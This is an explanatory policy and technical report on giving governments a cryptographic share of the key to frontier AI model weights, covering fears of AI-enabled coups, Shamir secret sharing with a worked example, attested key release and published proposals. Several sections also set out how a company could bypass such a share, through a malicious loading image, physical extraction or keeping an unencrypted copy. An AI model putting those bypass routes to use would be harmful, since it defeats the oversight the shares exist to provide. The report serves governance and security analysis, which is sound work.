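# Government regulators holding key shares to frontier AI model weights

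## Model weights, encryption keys and the two fears behind a government share

Under a government share in a frontier AI model, a public body would hold one piece of the cryptographic key that unlocks the model. So far this is only an idea. A small number of companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. A company that encrypts its model can split the key and give some pieces to its own executives or engineers, perhaps one to a board member, and one to a regulator, a security agency or a court. Depending on how the company splits the key, the public body could stop anyone from loading the model, load it without the company's help, or cast one vote in a group decision.

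Two conflicting worries lie behind the idea of a government share. One is that a few people at the top of an AI company could use a very capable model to take power. The other is that government officials could do the same, and that having some control over the model would help them.

### What weights are, and why a copy is worth so much

The model behind a modern chatbot is a very large file of numbers. Before training, the numbers are set more or less at random. Thousands of chips then process huge amounts of text and other data, adjusting the numbers slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. The final numbers are the weights, which the law and policy site Just Security defines as the trained parameters that encode what the model has learned. To run the model, a computer loads the weights and combines them with the user's input in a long series of simple calculations.

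A copy of that file is nearly as good as having trained the model, because almost all of the expense comes before the file exists. The US research organisation RAND (2024) compared the costs in a study of how to protect weights. It cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with a stolen copy would have needed only the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which a thief might work out from the weights, and computing power to run it, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). At that price, GPT-4's training bill would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens.

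Those models and prices are out of date, but the imbalance remains. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from RAND, the security firm Irregular and others, puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars and calls the weights the end-product of that investment.

A copy of the weights does not come with the people who could train the model's successor, and running it at scale takes a great many chips. But holding the weights gives more than any customer's account does. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and much of that training is stored in the weights. Gekker and colleagues note that training on a relatively small number of further examples can remove such safeguards and leave the model's abilities intact.

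Key shares make sense only for models whose weights the developer has kept private. Just Security points out that once a developer releases weights publicly, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025, nobody can take them back.

### From control of a model to control of a key

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a short secret number, can read it. *CryptoTensors* (2025) presents a file format for encrypted models. Its stated goal is that an attacker who has the entire file and can study it with any available tool should still find it computationally infeasible to extract anything useful without the key.

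Encryption lets anyone trying to control a model focus on a small key rather than on every copy of the weights. A frontier model's weights can fill terabytes, and a company may keep copies in many data centres, but the key is only a few dozen bytes. Whoever controls when the key is loaded into a machine controls, for most purposes, whether the model runs there. The key itself still needs protection, however. *CryptoTensors* assumes that a trustworthy service looks after the keys, and it leaves the protection of that service out of its scope.

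Controlling the key is also not quite the same as controlling the model, because the key holder still needs a copy of the encrypted file and the chips to run the model. A computer must decrypt the weights to run them, and at that point the encryption of the stored file no longer protects them. The main safeguard Gekker and colleagues describe for this stage is confidential computing, in which the chip protects data even while processing it. Such a chip can prove cryptographically which software it is running, and a key holder can demand that proof before releasing the key (attested key release). Gekker and colleagues add that the choice of who "generates, holds, and rotates" the keys has significant policy implications and needs attention early. In today's confidential-computing systems, they write, the hardware vendor manages the keys by default.

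Four terms recur from here on.

A *key share* is a piece of a key that is useless until someone combines it with other pieces. A *custodian* is a person or body that holds a share, such as a company's head of security, a regulator or a judge.

A *required share* is one that no combination of the other shares can replace. Its custodian can stop the others from decrypting the weights but cannot decrypt them alone. An old-fashioned safe-deposit box works this way, since it opens only with both the bank's key and the customer's.

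In *escrow*, an outside party holds enough key material to decrypt the data without the owner's help, much as a landlord keeps a spare key.

Keys can already be split this way. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) gives an example from medical statistics, in which several sites pool encrypted results. Each site keeps its own secret share of the key, and reading any pooled result requires a contribution from every site. The encrypted calculation matched the same calculation on open data to within about two parts in a trillion. The example shows that a group can hold a key jointly, but it involves summary statistics, which are tiny compared with a frontier model's weights. It doesn't establish how well the method would suit the daily running of a large AI service.

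### The two fears

The first fear is that the executives and senior staff who control a developer's AI systems could use them to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, states this fear most fully. People who seize power have always needed helpers, such as soldiers, civil servants and engineers, who can refuse or expose the plan. AI systems that outperform top human experts could do much of that work instead. A few executives with sole access to such systems could use them for weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, with no employee in a position to object. Forethought was writing about systems far more capable than those of April 2025, and it did not treat the danger as present then. It recommends that developers make their information security "robust against senior executives", which is unusual because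 the security department reports to those executives.

At least one developer, OpenAI, accepts part of the premise. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that no single lab should decide the pace of AI development and that democratic governments must set the rules. Under its plan, a federal body would test the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but would have no power to approve or block their deployment.

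The second fear is about the officials. Forethought lists heads of state and military officials alongside the leaders of AI projects as likely coup leaders, and warns that officials could demand exclusive access to the best systems on security grounds. Unlike a company, a government already commands soldiers, police and prosecutors, and a frontier model would add to that power.

Officials could gain a great deal without access to the weights. The James Madison Institute, a US think tank, argues that if government vetting lets officials hold up a company's revenue, they can extract concessions, and that concessions first sought in the public interest can become tools of control. By the summer of 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic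 and OpenAI. A White House official disputed part of this, telling CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' AI releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of CNBC's story. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how decisions about access are quietly moving out of open politics.

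A government share would answer the first fear by giving a role to the very institution that the second fear is about.

Better security may not address both fears, because most work on securing weights is about outsiders. RAND's 2024 study covers only the theft, copying and mimicry of weights, and its measures are meant for AI companies to carry out themselves. A chief executive who orders staff to load a model for a private purpose doesn't need to breach any security, because the staff have the credentials and the executive has authority over them. Limiting the number of people who can reach the weights is sensible against spies, but it can make misuse by an executive easier because fewer people need to cooperate. OpenAI's blueprint does ask for protection against insider threats, but such measures usually target employees who get around the rules rather than the leaders who write them.

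Strong security does little against officials either. An agency with a court order, a contract or a credible threat does not need to hack anything, because the company will give it access to the weights. In both cases, the risk comes from people the system recognises as authorised. A key share affects this problem by changing whose authorisation the system needs.

### Necessary, sufficient, or one vote among several

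Whether the government should hold a key depends on what its share would let it do. A public body's share could be necessary to decrypt the weights, sufficient to decrypt them, or one vote among several, and each arrangement gives different parties control over access.

| Role of the government's share | Can the company open the weights without the government? | Can the government open them without the company? | What the government gains |
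|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary (a required share) | No | No | A veto |
| Sufficient (escrow) | Yes, if it keeps a full key of its own | Yes | Independent use of the model |
| One vote among several | Yes, if enough other custodians agree | No, unless enough other custodians agree | Influence that depends on who the others are |

A necessary share most directly addresses the first fear, because neither company leaders nor the public body could decrypt the weights without the other's participation. It only partly addresses the second. The official holding the share could not run the model alone, but could demand something in return for consent, an argument the James Madison Institute makes about vetting that also applies to keys.

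A sufficient share has nearly the opposite effect. Strictly, it is not a "share" as defined above, since it is complete on its own. If the company keeps a working key, escrow does not restrain the company's leadership. It adds a second party that can run the model, which does not help someone who supports a government share because of what executives might do. If the government held the only complete key, it would also have a veto.

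A regulator's share is harder to judge from the outside when it is one vote among several. This arrangement relies on a threshold scheme, which splits a key so that any sufficiently large group of custodians can rebuild it. If a regulator is one of five custodians and any three can open the weights, the regulator's choice matters only when exactly two of the other four are willing. If the company's chief executive can count on three of those four, the regulator's share makes no difference. But if three of the five are a regulator, an intelligence agency and a government department that all take orders from the president, the executive branch could open the weights by itself, whatever the charter says about shared control.

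So the number of custodians means little unless we know who can direct or dismiss them. The same is true of a necessary share. It gives an independent court the same cryptographic veto as an official whom the president can fire at will, but the president has far more influence over how the official uses it.

### The position in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no known law or contract gives any government a key share over a company's frontier model. This finding is most reliable for the main US federal measure, whose text is public. It is less reliable for defence contracts, pending bills, and state, European and Chinese law, where such a provision could more easily have gone unnoticed.

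The federal measure is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", those whose hacking ability passes a threshold that the government sets through a classified process. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would work with the government to choose those partners. Nothing in that section of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The order does not mention keys, and the government would need the developer's cooperation each time it wanted early access.

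Few people have seen the framework itself. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials finished it by 1 August and previewed it only to selected companies, and that more than 25 organisations had asked the White House to publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026) and on 13 October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System*, 2026). A term about custody of weights would be surprising in a voluntary testing scheme, but the public cannot rule one out.

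Most mainstream proposals for securing weights don't involve a government key share. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four options for the United States: security standards that a federal body enforces, a security authorisation for developers who sell to the government, certification by an industry consortium, and self-regulation with government help. The strictest would include inspections, government penetration tests and the power to suspend a company's operations. None of the four, as the paper's summary describes them, would give the government part of a key.

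A different kind of share, stock in AI companies, was under discussion by November 2026. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) weighs mechanisms for the US government to own parts of these companies. Stock can give the government a claim on profits and perhaps a say in who runs the company, but by itself would not let it stop anyone from loading a model.

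## How a required share works and what a refusal stops

Unlike a stockholder, a regulator with a required key share could keep a model from loading by withholding that share. What else a refusal could stop depends on how the company encrypts, loads and runs the weights, because a key controls only the steps that need it.

### From the weights to the master key

The company encrypts the weights with a *data key*, a random number that is usually 256 bits long. It then encrypts, or *wraps*, the data key with a second key, the *master key*, and stores the wrapped key beside the weights. A machine needs the data key to run the model, and only the master key can unwrap it.

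The second key makes it easier to change who can open the model. The company can wrap the small data key again under a new master key without re-encrypting the huge file of weights.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security firm Pattern Labs and the frontier developer Anthropic, puts the master key in a key management service. The service uses the key on behalf of authorised programs and never releases it, so decrypting the weights requires permission under the service's policy, not knowledge of the key. Whoever administers the service can change that policy. In the paper's example, an intruder takes over the company's administrator account at a cloud provider, edits the policy and decrypts the weights. A chief executive with authority over the administrator could order the same edit.

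If the company's own key service had a rule requiring the regulator's approval, the company could change that rule. A government share binds the company only if the government holds a number the company lacks, on a machine the company does not run.

### Shamir's scheme and the list of groups that may open

The standard way of splitting a key comes from *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979), which begins with a puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock their papers in a cabinet so that they can open it only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock. That takes 462 locks, one for each possible group of five, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

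Shamir replaced the padlocks with a curve. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. To split a secret so that any k custodians can recover it, the person doing the splitting picks a polynomial

q(x) = a₀ + a₁x + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

in which a₀ is the secret and the other coefficients are random. Custodian 1 receives q(1), custodian 2 receives q(2), and so on. Any k of them can work out the curve and read off its value at x = 0, which is the secret.

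The arithmetic is modulo a prime number p, so results wrap round like the hours on a clock with p hours. This ensures that k − 1 custodians who pool their points learn nothing about the secret, however much computing power they have. For every possible secret from 0 to p − 1, exactly one polynomial passes through their points and has that secret as its value at zero, so all the secrets remain equally likely.

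A threshold scheme treats every share alike. An *access structure* is a more general description that lists the groups of custodians who may open something together. A share is required when its custodian belongs to every group on the list. For a frontier model, each group might consist of the government and any two of the company's head of security, its chief scientist and a member of its board.

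A government's key share is required only if the weights can't be opened without it. *GOVERNR* (Datta, Chua and Gu, 2023) presents a tool for storing confidential research data in which a university and an outside ombudsman can each hold a key share. Neither can open the data alone, but the researcher who owns the data can open it without the ombudsman, because the two shares are meant for cases where the researcher has left or won't cooperate. That suits a research archive, but if an AI company kept its own emergency key in the same way, the government's share would no longer be required, even if the contract said it was.

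### A worked example

Real keys are too long for calculations by hand, but the same steps work modulo 17, where the only numbers are 0 to 16. In this example, the master key is 11.

The first split, between the government and the company, uses only addition. The government's share is a random number, here 6. The company's part is the number that brings the total to 11, which is 5.

The company then splits its 5 among three custodians so that any two can act. It chooses a straight line that passes through 5 at x = 0 and has a random slope. The slope here also happens to be 5, so the line is f(x) = 5 + 5x.

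| Company custodian | x | 5 + 5x | Share (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of security | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Chief scientist | 2 | 15 | 15 |
| Board member | 3 | 20 | 3 |

Any two of them can recover the 5:

- The head of security and the chief scientist hold 10 at x = 1 and 15 at x = 2. The line rises by 5 per step, so one step back from 10 is 5.
- The chief scientist and the board member hold 15 and 3. The change is −12, which is 5 modulo 17, and two steps back from 15 is again 5.
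- The head of security and the board member are two steps apart. The change from 10 to 3 is −7, or 10 modulo 17, which makes 5 per step. One step back from 10 is 5.

With the government's 6, any of these pairs gets 5 + 6 = 11 and can unwrap the data key.

One company custodian alone cannot work out the company's part. The head of security, for example, knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. If the company's part were 0, the slope would be 10; if it were 7, the slope would be 3. Every value from 0 to 16 fits exactly one slope, so the head of security cannot rule any of them out.

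Without the government's share, even all three company custodians together cannot narrow down the master key. They know that it is 5 plus some number from 0 to 16, so it could be any of the 17 possible keys, all equally likely. The official who holds the 6 cannot narrow it down either. Anyone could try all 17 keys in this toy case, but a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, which is too many to try.

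This secrecy assumes that nobody kept a copy of the 11. If a company engineer chooses the master key, works out the shares and sends the 6 to a regulator, the company has had the whole key from the start. The parties can avoid this by never assembling the key. In the medical system in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling*, each site contributes in turn to a joint public key, which anyone can use to encrypt. A company and a government could create a master key in the same way and encrypt the data key with its public half.

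Shares also need replacing, because *TeeDAO* (2026) notes that a stolen share in classic secret sharing stays valid indefinitely. Shamir's remedy is to draw a new curve through the same secret. If the company switches to the line 5 + 9x, its custodians receive 14, 6 and 15. A thief who combines the head of security's old 10 with the chief scientist's new 6 gets 14 instead of the secret, 5. The government and the company can refresh their split too. They could add 3 to the government's share and subtract 3 from the company's part, which gives 9 and 2 and still makes 11.

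Old shares still work together, though. When an official leaves office with a copy of the old 6, the refresh protects the model only if the company's custodians have deleted their old shares. Otherwise, the old 6 and the company's old 5 still add up to 11.

### Why a vote in a threshold scheme is weaker

A company could instead offer the government one share in a plain 3-of-5 scheme, in which any three of the five shares open the weights. Five shares make ten possible groups of three, and the government belongs to six of them. The other four groups are made up entirely of other custodians, and any of these groups can open the weights without the government's consent.

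Giving the government extra shares does not fix this. Shamir suggested giving senior people more shares. In his example, a company president holds three, each vice-president two and each other executive one, and any three shares can sign a cheque. The signature scheme in *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026) can create levels of authority in the same way. If any three of five shares open the weights and the government holds two, it needs only one other custodian instead of two, but it has no veto because the other three shares can still open the weights. With a third share it would have a veto, but it could also open the weights alone, as in escrow.

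Suppose the government holds w of n shares and opening the weights takes k. The government has a veto if the other custodians hold fewer than k shares, so n − w < k. It cannot open the weights alone if w < k. Both conditions can hold only when n is at most 2k − 2. For a 3-of-5 scheme that limit is 4, so any number of shares that gives the government a veto also lets it open the weights alone.

| Scheme | Government holds | Can the others open without it? | Can it open alone? | Others it needs |
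|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1 share | Yes, any three of the four | No | Two |
| 3 of 5 | 2 shares | Yes, if all three agree | No | One |
| 3 of 5 | 3 shares | No | Yes | None |
| 4 of 5 | 2 shares | No | No | Two |
| Split by addition, as in the worked example | The 6 | No | No | Two |

The last two rows have the same access structure, but the split by addition protects the veto better because the company can reorganise its own shares without affecting it. If the company adds a fourth custodian, the line 5 + 5x at x = 4 gives that custodian a share of 25, or 8 modulo 17, and opening the weights still requires the government's 6. In the 4-of-5 scheme, one more company share would let the company open the weights by itself, so the government would have to keep count of the company's shares for as long as the model existed.

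Shamir wrote that giving every member a veto "can paralyze the activities of the group", and a required share gives the government a veto. A required share can also paralyse the company by accident, if a device fails or an official dies with the only copy. The government can reduce this risk by splitting its own share. If that share is 6, the line 6 + 4x would give three public offices 10, 14 and 1, and any two of them could rebuild the 6.

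### Using the key without leaving a copy behind

If custodians rebuilt the master key on a company server, the company could keep it after the government's first approval and never ask again. In Shamir's cheque-signing example, executives insert their cards into a device that makes a temporary copy of the key, signs the cheque and then destroys the copy.

With threshold decryption, the master key never exists in one place. Each custodian's machine applies its own share to the wrapped data key and sends back a partial result. Combining enough partial results gives the data key. The software service Thetacrypt includes schemes of this kind, and *Thetacrypt* (2025) notes that the simpler protocols need only one round of messages. The government could therefore give its approval in a single reply from its machine.

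Official standards are still at an early stage. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, issued its first call for such multi-party schemes in January. It was still holding preview talks in October, and the full submissions were to come later.

Threshold decryption protects the master key, but the machine that runs the model still holds the complete data key and the decrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this is unavoidable for now, because methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet mature enough for models this large. A company that could copy the data key or the weights from the machine would need the government's approval only once.

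Attested key release is meant to prevent that copying. The chip maker NVIDIA publishes a design for it, and NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the order of events:

1. The model's owner builds and signs the software that will load the model, encrypts the weights, and writes a policy that lists the approved software, hardware and settings.
2. The data centre starts a protected virtual machine with that software. The rest of the computer cannot read the machine's memory.
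3. A verifier sends the machine a fresh random number. The machine replies with signed measurements of its processor, AI chips, firmware and software, tied to that number so that nobody can replay an old reply.
4. The verifier compares the measurements with the approved values and rejects anything out of date or unexpected.
5. The key service releases the key to that machine over a secure channel.
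6. The machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and begins to answer requests.

A government share would come in at the fifth step. The government's machine would independently check the evidence and send its partial result in a form only the protected machine could read. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's version, the protected machine includes a temporary public key in its signed evidence, and the key service encrypts its reply with that key, so someone copying the traffic in the data centre would get nothing useful.

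Both designs, however, are meant to let a company run its model in someone else's data centre without the data centre's owner stealing the weights. The model's owner writes the software and sets the policy, but with a government share, the model's owner is the party the system has to restrain. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a malicious software image from the model's provider among the things the design does not protect against. If the company's software secretly saved the decrypted weights to a disk, the attestation would still correctly report that the approved software was running.

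The government would therefore have to inspect the software before approving it, then confirm that the approved program matched the inspected code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend opening the source code to every party and using a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the code separately and checks that the results are identical. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial of shared approval with a small public model, in which the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic could each approve or deny the computations. For a frontier model, a public body would need engineers who could read a large, constantly changing codebase.

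The hardware is a weak point too. Researchers have published attacks that break this kind of protection. NVIDIA's design is not meant to stop physical attacks, and a company that wants to bypass a government share has the machines in its own buildings or its supplier's. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both tamper-resistant hardware and shared control of models as unsolved.

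Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe the gaps in more detail in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft on how a company might reach Security Level 5, the highest level RAND defined for protecting weights. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, they write, memory isolation and code checking still depend on the host computer's main processor. They want the AI chip itself to control both functions and to resist tampering wherever it handles unencrypted data. They aim to secure frontier AI at this level in 2028 or 2029, but do not know whether suitable chips will be available in time.

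Until then, a required share would be most reliable against a company whose engineers follow the procedures or fear getting caught. Company leaders with enough time, money and willing hardware specialists might be able to extract the weights from a machine the government had approved.

### Where a refusal takes effect

The draft standards already include two-person rules for handling weights. Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to authorise operations on the weights or their keys, at least one of whom must hold the highest of five internal clearances. A company could enforce the rule with split keys or an approval system. Because everyone involved would work for the company, the rule would stop a single rogue employee but not executives who choose the custodians. A government share would add a custodian those executives could not choose, at some or all of four points.

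A refusal has the most effect on a stored model that nobody is running. The encrypted file stays unreadable wherever it is, including on a thief's computer.

This works only if no unencrypted copy of the weights exists. Training normally produces one, along with many saved versions of the unfinished model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two solutions. The company can destroy the unencrypted weights once it has made the encrypted version, or it can train the model inside protected hardware and never have access to the unencrypted weights. With the first, the regulator has to take the company's word, since nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a file. Training in protected hardware would be better, but it is much more ambitious, and the paper doesn't cover how to design such a system. The data key would also have to be generated inside the protected hardware. Otherwise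 the company could copy it at the start and never need the master key.

**Loading into a computing cluster.** A machine needs the data key when it starts up, so a refusal stops the company from putting the model on new machines or restarting it on old ones. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a test in which someone disables the key. Decryption should then fail at startup, and the service should not run on access it had earlier.

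**Transfer to a new site.** Machines at a new site need their own key release, so the government can make a disk of encrypted weights unusable there by withholding its share, though it can't stop anyone from moving the disk. The SL5 draft would make such moves easier to notice. It confines each group of machines that handle weights to one building, forbids direct network links between these groups, and limits how fast data can leave, so a whole model would have to travel on encrypted physical media.

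Attestation identifies a chip but does not by itself show where the chip is, and Reuel and colleagues list verifying a chip's location as an open problem, so the government would need its own record of which chips were in which building. The approved software must also never pass the weights from one running machine to another, because one approval could then end up covering any number of machines.

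Once the weights are in a machine's memory, running the model no longer requires the key. If the official refuses to provide a key share the next day, the model keeps answering requests until the machine restarts. An executive who expected a refusal would make sure the model was already loaded.

As NVIDIA points out, whoever runs the data centre can cut the electricity or the network at any time. This gives the company a power that the government lacks, since an official with only a key share has to wait for the next step that requires it. The share also doesn't control what people ask a running model to do, so an executive could misuse a model on already approved machines without further approval from anyone.

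### Permissions that expire

If the government makes its permission temporary, it can stop a model that is already running. The approved software would keep the key only for a fixed period. Before the period ended, the machine would send fresh evidence of its state and request a renewal. Without a renewal, it would erase the key and the weights from its memory and stop.

Security staff already replace keys on a schedule, and the time for which a key may be used is called its *cryptoperiod* (Encryption Consulting, *What Is Key Management and Why Does It Matter?*, 2020). But a cryptoperiod is a rule for people to follow, and an old key still decrypts the files encrypted with it. An expiring permission needs software that deletes the key and a clock that the company cannot stop or turn back. It also needs checks after startup. NVIDIA's sequence ends once the model is serving requests, whereas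 Thiergart and colleagues ask companies to verify attestations continuously and keep logs that reveal tampering.

With a shorter period, a refusal takes effect sooner, but the company needs more renewals. If the period is T days, a model can keep running for up to T days after a refusal, and a company with N clusters needs about 365 × N / T renewals a year. The figures below assume 20 clusters, a number chosen only for illustration.

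| Renewal period | Longest a model runs after a refusal | Renewals a year for 20 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 days | About 80 |
| 30 days | 30 days | About 240 |
| 1 day | 1 day | 7,300 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 175,200 |

An official could study 80 requests a year with some care. At 240, one would arrive about every working day. Nobody could seriously examine 7,300. A 90-day delay is far too long if the purpose is to interrupt a seizure of power.

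Scheduled renewals are only part of the work. NVIDIA's list of routine events that operators must plan for includes reboots, restarts of the protected machine, resets of the AI chips and key changes. After many of these, a machine has to load the weights again. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* also requires new approved values when the firmware, the drivers or the software that serves the model changes. A company that updates that software every week would need the government to approve a new version every week.

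With this many requests, the official will tend to approve them automatically. Almost all will be routine. A mistaken refusal cuts off customers at once and brings an angry call from the company, while a mistaken approval may have no visible result for months. The sensible response is to program the government's machine to approve any request that matches the approved list.

The share still has some value when consent is automatic, because the official can switch the machine to refusing. With hourly renewals, every running copy would then stop within the hour. But the official now has to notice in time that something is wrong. The requests would give little warning, because they contain evidence about hardware and software but not about what someone is using the model for.

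Short renewal periods also make the government's approval service a single point of failure. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* calls for systems to "fail closed", meaning that a machine without valid evidence gets no key. If the approval service went down for longer than the renewal period, every copy of the model would stop, including any that hospitals or power companies relied on. Companies would have good reason to ask for a grace period, which would delay the effect of a refusal, or for a spare approval key on their own premises, which would let them run the model even if the government refused.

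A more workable arrangement would have officials decide only unusual requests. The government's machine could automatically renew permission for the same model on the same chips with the same software. An official would decide whether to allow a new model, a new site, a large increase in the number of machines or a change to the code that handles the weights. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when someone needs to decrypt the weights. The government could do the same with its key share for a model that the company seldom loads.

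A company's newest internal model is unlikely to fit that description. Researchers may run it all day and keep changing the software around it, so without restrictions, the model that executives could most easily misuse would also produce the most requests. The SL5 draft would ban interactive coding on the machines that hold the weights and require staff to test and sign all code before it runs there. Experiments would run on other machines in the company's closed network. An official might then have few enough code changes to review each one properly.

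## Proposals to give governments a share

Only two known proposals, from 2025 and 2026, would have public bodies control the decryption of a frontier model's weights. Of these, only the 2025 proposal mentions a national regulator as a possible keyholder. A few others would give governments a similar veto by letting them approve training runs or set the rules for AI chips. No known proposal names a security agency as keyholder or works out in detail an arrangement in which a company and its own country's regulator must each contribute a share of the key.

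### A regulator with the decryption key

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) is a plan for halting the training of dangerously powerful models. One author belongs to the campaign group PauseAI. One of the plan's mechanisms is *model locking*, in which AI chips encrypt the weights during training. Researchers could still train and test the model on those chips, but nobody could deploy it or move it elsewhere until an outside body issued a decryption key. That body could be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators. Governments would require companies to use such chips for large or high-risk training runs.

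Locking is meant to delay a model's release until someone outside the company has judged the risks. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that it does not stop the company from misusing the model internally. That is a serious gap for anyone worried about company leaders, because an executive planning to seize power would not need to release the model.

The basic version also gives the regulator more than a veto. The outside body alone controls the keys, and the paper allows it to decrypt and run the model on its own chips. A regulator that also had a copy of the encrypted file could therefore use the model without the company, as in escrow. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention a remedy, requiring several parties to authorise a release jointly, but in only one sentence and without saying who the parties should be.

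### Vetoes over training runs and chips

Other proposals apply the same cryptography before a model exists. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a "start switch" for risky training runs that works only when several parties have signed. Within one country, the signatories could be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The paper compares the switch to the code locks on nuclear weapons. It calls the idea speculative and says perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it, partly because it could "concentrate enormous power" in the hands of those with a veto.

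Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a treaty on advanced chips under which the chips for a large training run would start only when every party had approved the work. Belfield calls this "akin to distributing a veto", and its main purpose is to make smuggled chips useless. The cryptographic veto appears only in the international part of the plan. Domestic regulators might one day approve training runs and releases in advance, but through ordinary legal permission.

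*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) collects several of these ideas. In one, from Petrie and colleagues, chips would need operating licences approved by all, or a majority, of a defined set of governments. The paper also reports that earlier researchers called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven".

Two related papers propose ways to give governments a say over the rules that AI chips enforce. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a second processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof case, to enforce rules about what the chip may do. One possible rule would require the chip to encrypt weights before they leave it, perhaps so that only certain other chips could decrypt them. Anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states" could have the power to change the rules.

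*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes AI chips that would accept new rules only if all participating states, or a large fraction of them, had signed the rules. The paper argues that a state that is militarily strong today but falling behind in AI might feel pressure to use its forces while it still has the advantage, and that a lasting say over how others use AI would give it less reason to do so. States that can make their own chips could still leave the agreement gradually, though the others would have some time to react.

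A veto that applies only to training can keep a company from building a dangerous model, but it does not restrict how the company uses weights it already has. An executive could misuse an existing model without starting a new training run.

### Forethought's nine founding states

The fullest proposal for sharing control of the weights themselves is Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (26 January 2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Under the proposal, a coalition of democracies would jointly develop AGI in an organisation modelled on Intelsat, which governments set up to run communications satellites. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, and the project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic,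 OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build its models.

The note names nine founding members. Five form the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the note describes as essential to the supply of advanced chips.

The project would, "if technically feasible", encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them required two-thirds of the founders to agree. A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests Shamir's secret-sharing scheme or something similar. Each founder has an equal say, whatever its size or investment, so six of the nine must agree to decrypt the weights and any four can block decryption.

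| Founders acting together | Can they open the weights? | Can they block opening? |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | No | No |
| The United States and three others | No | Yes |
| The four chip-supply countries | No | Yes |
| All of the Five Eyes | No, they are one short | Yes |
| The United States and five others | Yes | Yes |
| Six of the eight founders other than the United States | Yes | Yes |

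The nine founders can form 84 different groups of six. The United States belongs to 56 of them, and the other 28 could open the weights without it. No founder holds a required share.

Requiring approval from two-thirds of the nine founders, rather than all of them, makes the system much easier to run. For example, if each founder independently had a 90% chance of approving a reasonable request in time, all nine would approve 39% of the time, while at least six would approve 99% of the time.

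The United States has far more power in the project's ordinary votes, where it holds 52% and the eight other founders hold 15% between them. It could settle most questions alone, which the note defends as a concession needed to get it to join. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With 52%, the United States could veto any of them. But its vote has no effect on the cryptography, so six other founders could break the rules and decrypt the weights over its objection.

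The attached draft treaty places weaker checks on the United States than the note does. It requires two-thirds of the votes for a major decision but omits the second condition, about the founders. It also lets companies buy equity that carries no votes. If companies bought all of the 23% open to outside investors, and only voting equity counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could make major decisions by itself. The draft treaty also doesn't mention the split key, which would matter even more as a check on the United States in that case.

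### Guarding against the United States

Splitting the key is meant to guard against what Forethought's note calls defection. Half of the project's computing power would be on American soil, and the US government might take full control of the data centres once the project had built AGI. It would then have the machines and the encrypted files but only one of the six shares it needed.

The remaining founders would host the other half of the computing power, so six of them could keep using the model on their own territory.

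This protection depends on the United States having no unencrypted copy. The project would hire companies to train the models, and the note's three examples are all American or American-owned, so the US government could demand any copy left over from training. A split key also can't stop a model that is already running when officials arrive.

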